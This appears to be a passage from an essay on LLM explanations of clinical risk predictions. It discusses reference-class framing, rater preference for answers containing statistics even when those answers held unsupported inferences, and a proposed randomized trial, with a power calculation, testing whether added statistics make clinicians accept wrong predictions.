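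This makes the choice of reference class more important. Ahmed and colleagues describe their cohort figures as "normative benchmarks" for the patient's profile. A patient with a 40% predicted risk is well above their cohort's 30-day return rate of 26.60%. If the explanation instead used frequent visitors with a return rate of 55% (an invented figure), the same patient would be below average. Sources would support both comparisons, but a clinician might arrange a follow-up after reading the first and not the second.

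Fagerlin and colleagues studied women making a hypothetical choice about their own health, so the effect on clinicians could be much larger or smaller. A cautious explanation would give the patient's absolute risk first, name the comparison group, and avoid phrases such as "only slightly above average" that imply how worried the reader should be.

### Preferring answers with statistics

In the Data Commons experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues asked raters unfamiliar with the project to compare answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without the retrieved tables of statistics. When the answer used the tables, raters preferred it in 92% of 24 cases with the smaller query writer and in all 29 cases with the larger one.

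These preferences cannot show that the answers were accurate. The 29 answers that won every comparison contained an average of one wrong or unsupported inference each. The raters may not have noticed the bad inferences, or may have noticed some and still found the figures more useful than a vague answer.

Raters may also have preferred some answers simply because they contained more numbers. The other half of the experiment placed a database figure beside each number from the language model's memory. Raters preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's in 62% of cases with the smaller model and 76% with the larger one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the extra statistics in the trained models' answers explain part of this preference, even though the smaller model's own figures were rarely right.

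Readers often have good reason to prefer specific figures, because they can check them and act on them. But a developer who improves explanations by asking readers which version they prefer will tend to add statistics and smooth the prose, whether or not the conclusions become more accurate. In NEURON, the LLM judge's scores for the narratives similarly rose far more for plausibility than for faithfulness.

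### The missing experiment

None of these experiments showed clinicians the same explanation with and without retrieved statistics while also making some of the predictions wrong. Zhu and colleagues compared the quality of explanations for deaths in intensive care, not their effect on decisions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied how sonographers respond to AI predictions and explanations, write that the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions "remains poorly understood." *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), a survey of clinicians, recommends combining written reasons with retrieved evidence or similar patients, but leaves the question of whether explanations help clinicians notice a language model's invented claims to later work.

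A suitable experiment would randomly assign clinicians to one of three versions of each explanation. One would describe only the patient's data and the SHAP values. Another would add statistics about the right comparison group. The third, a placebo, would instead add accurate statistics about a group that has little to do with the patient. If the placebo raised acceptance as much as the relevant statistics did, clinicians would be responding to the presence of numbers rather than their meaning.

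The main result should be the share of right predictions that clinicians accept minus the share of wrong predictions they accept. In the invented example at the start, this difference is 50 percentage points for the clinician who distinguishes right predictions from wrong ones and zero for the one who accepts 70% of both. The researchers should record each clinician's judgment before showing the prediction, so that they can tell whether the prediction changed it.

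Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose statistics led clinicians to accept 60% of wrong predictions instead of 50%. The researchers would need about 390 wrong predictions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. If one prediction in five is wrong, that means about 1,950 predictions per version, or nearly 100 clinicians reading 20 each. The study would need to be larger still because decisions by the same clinician are not independent.
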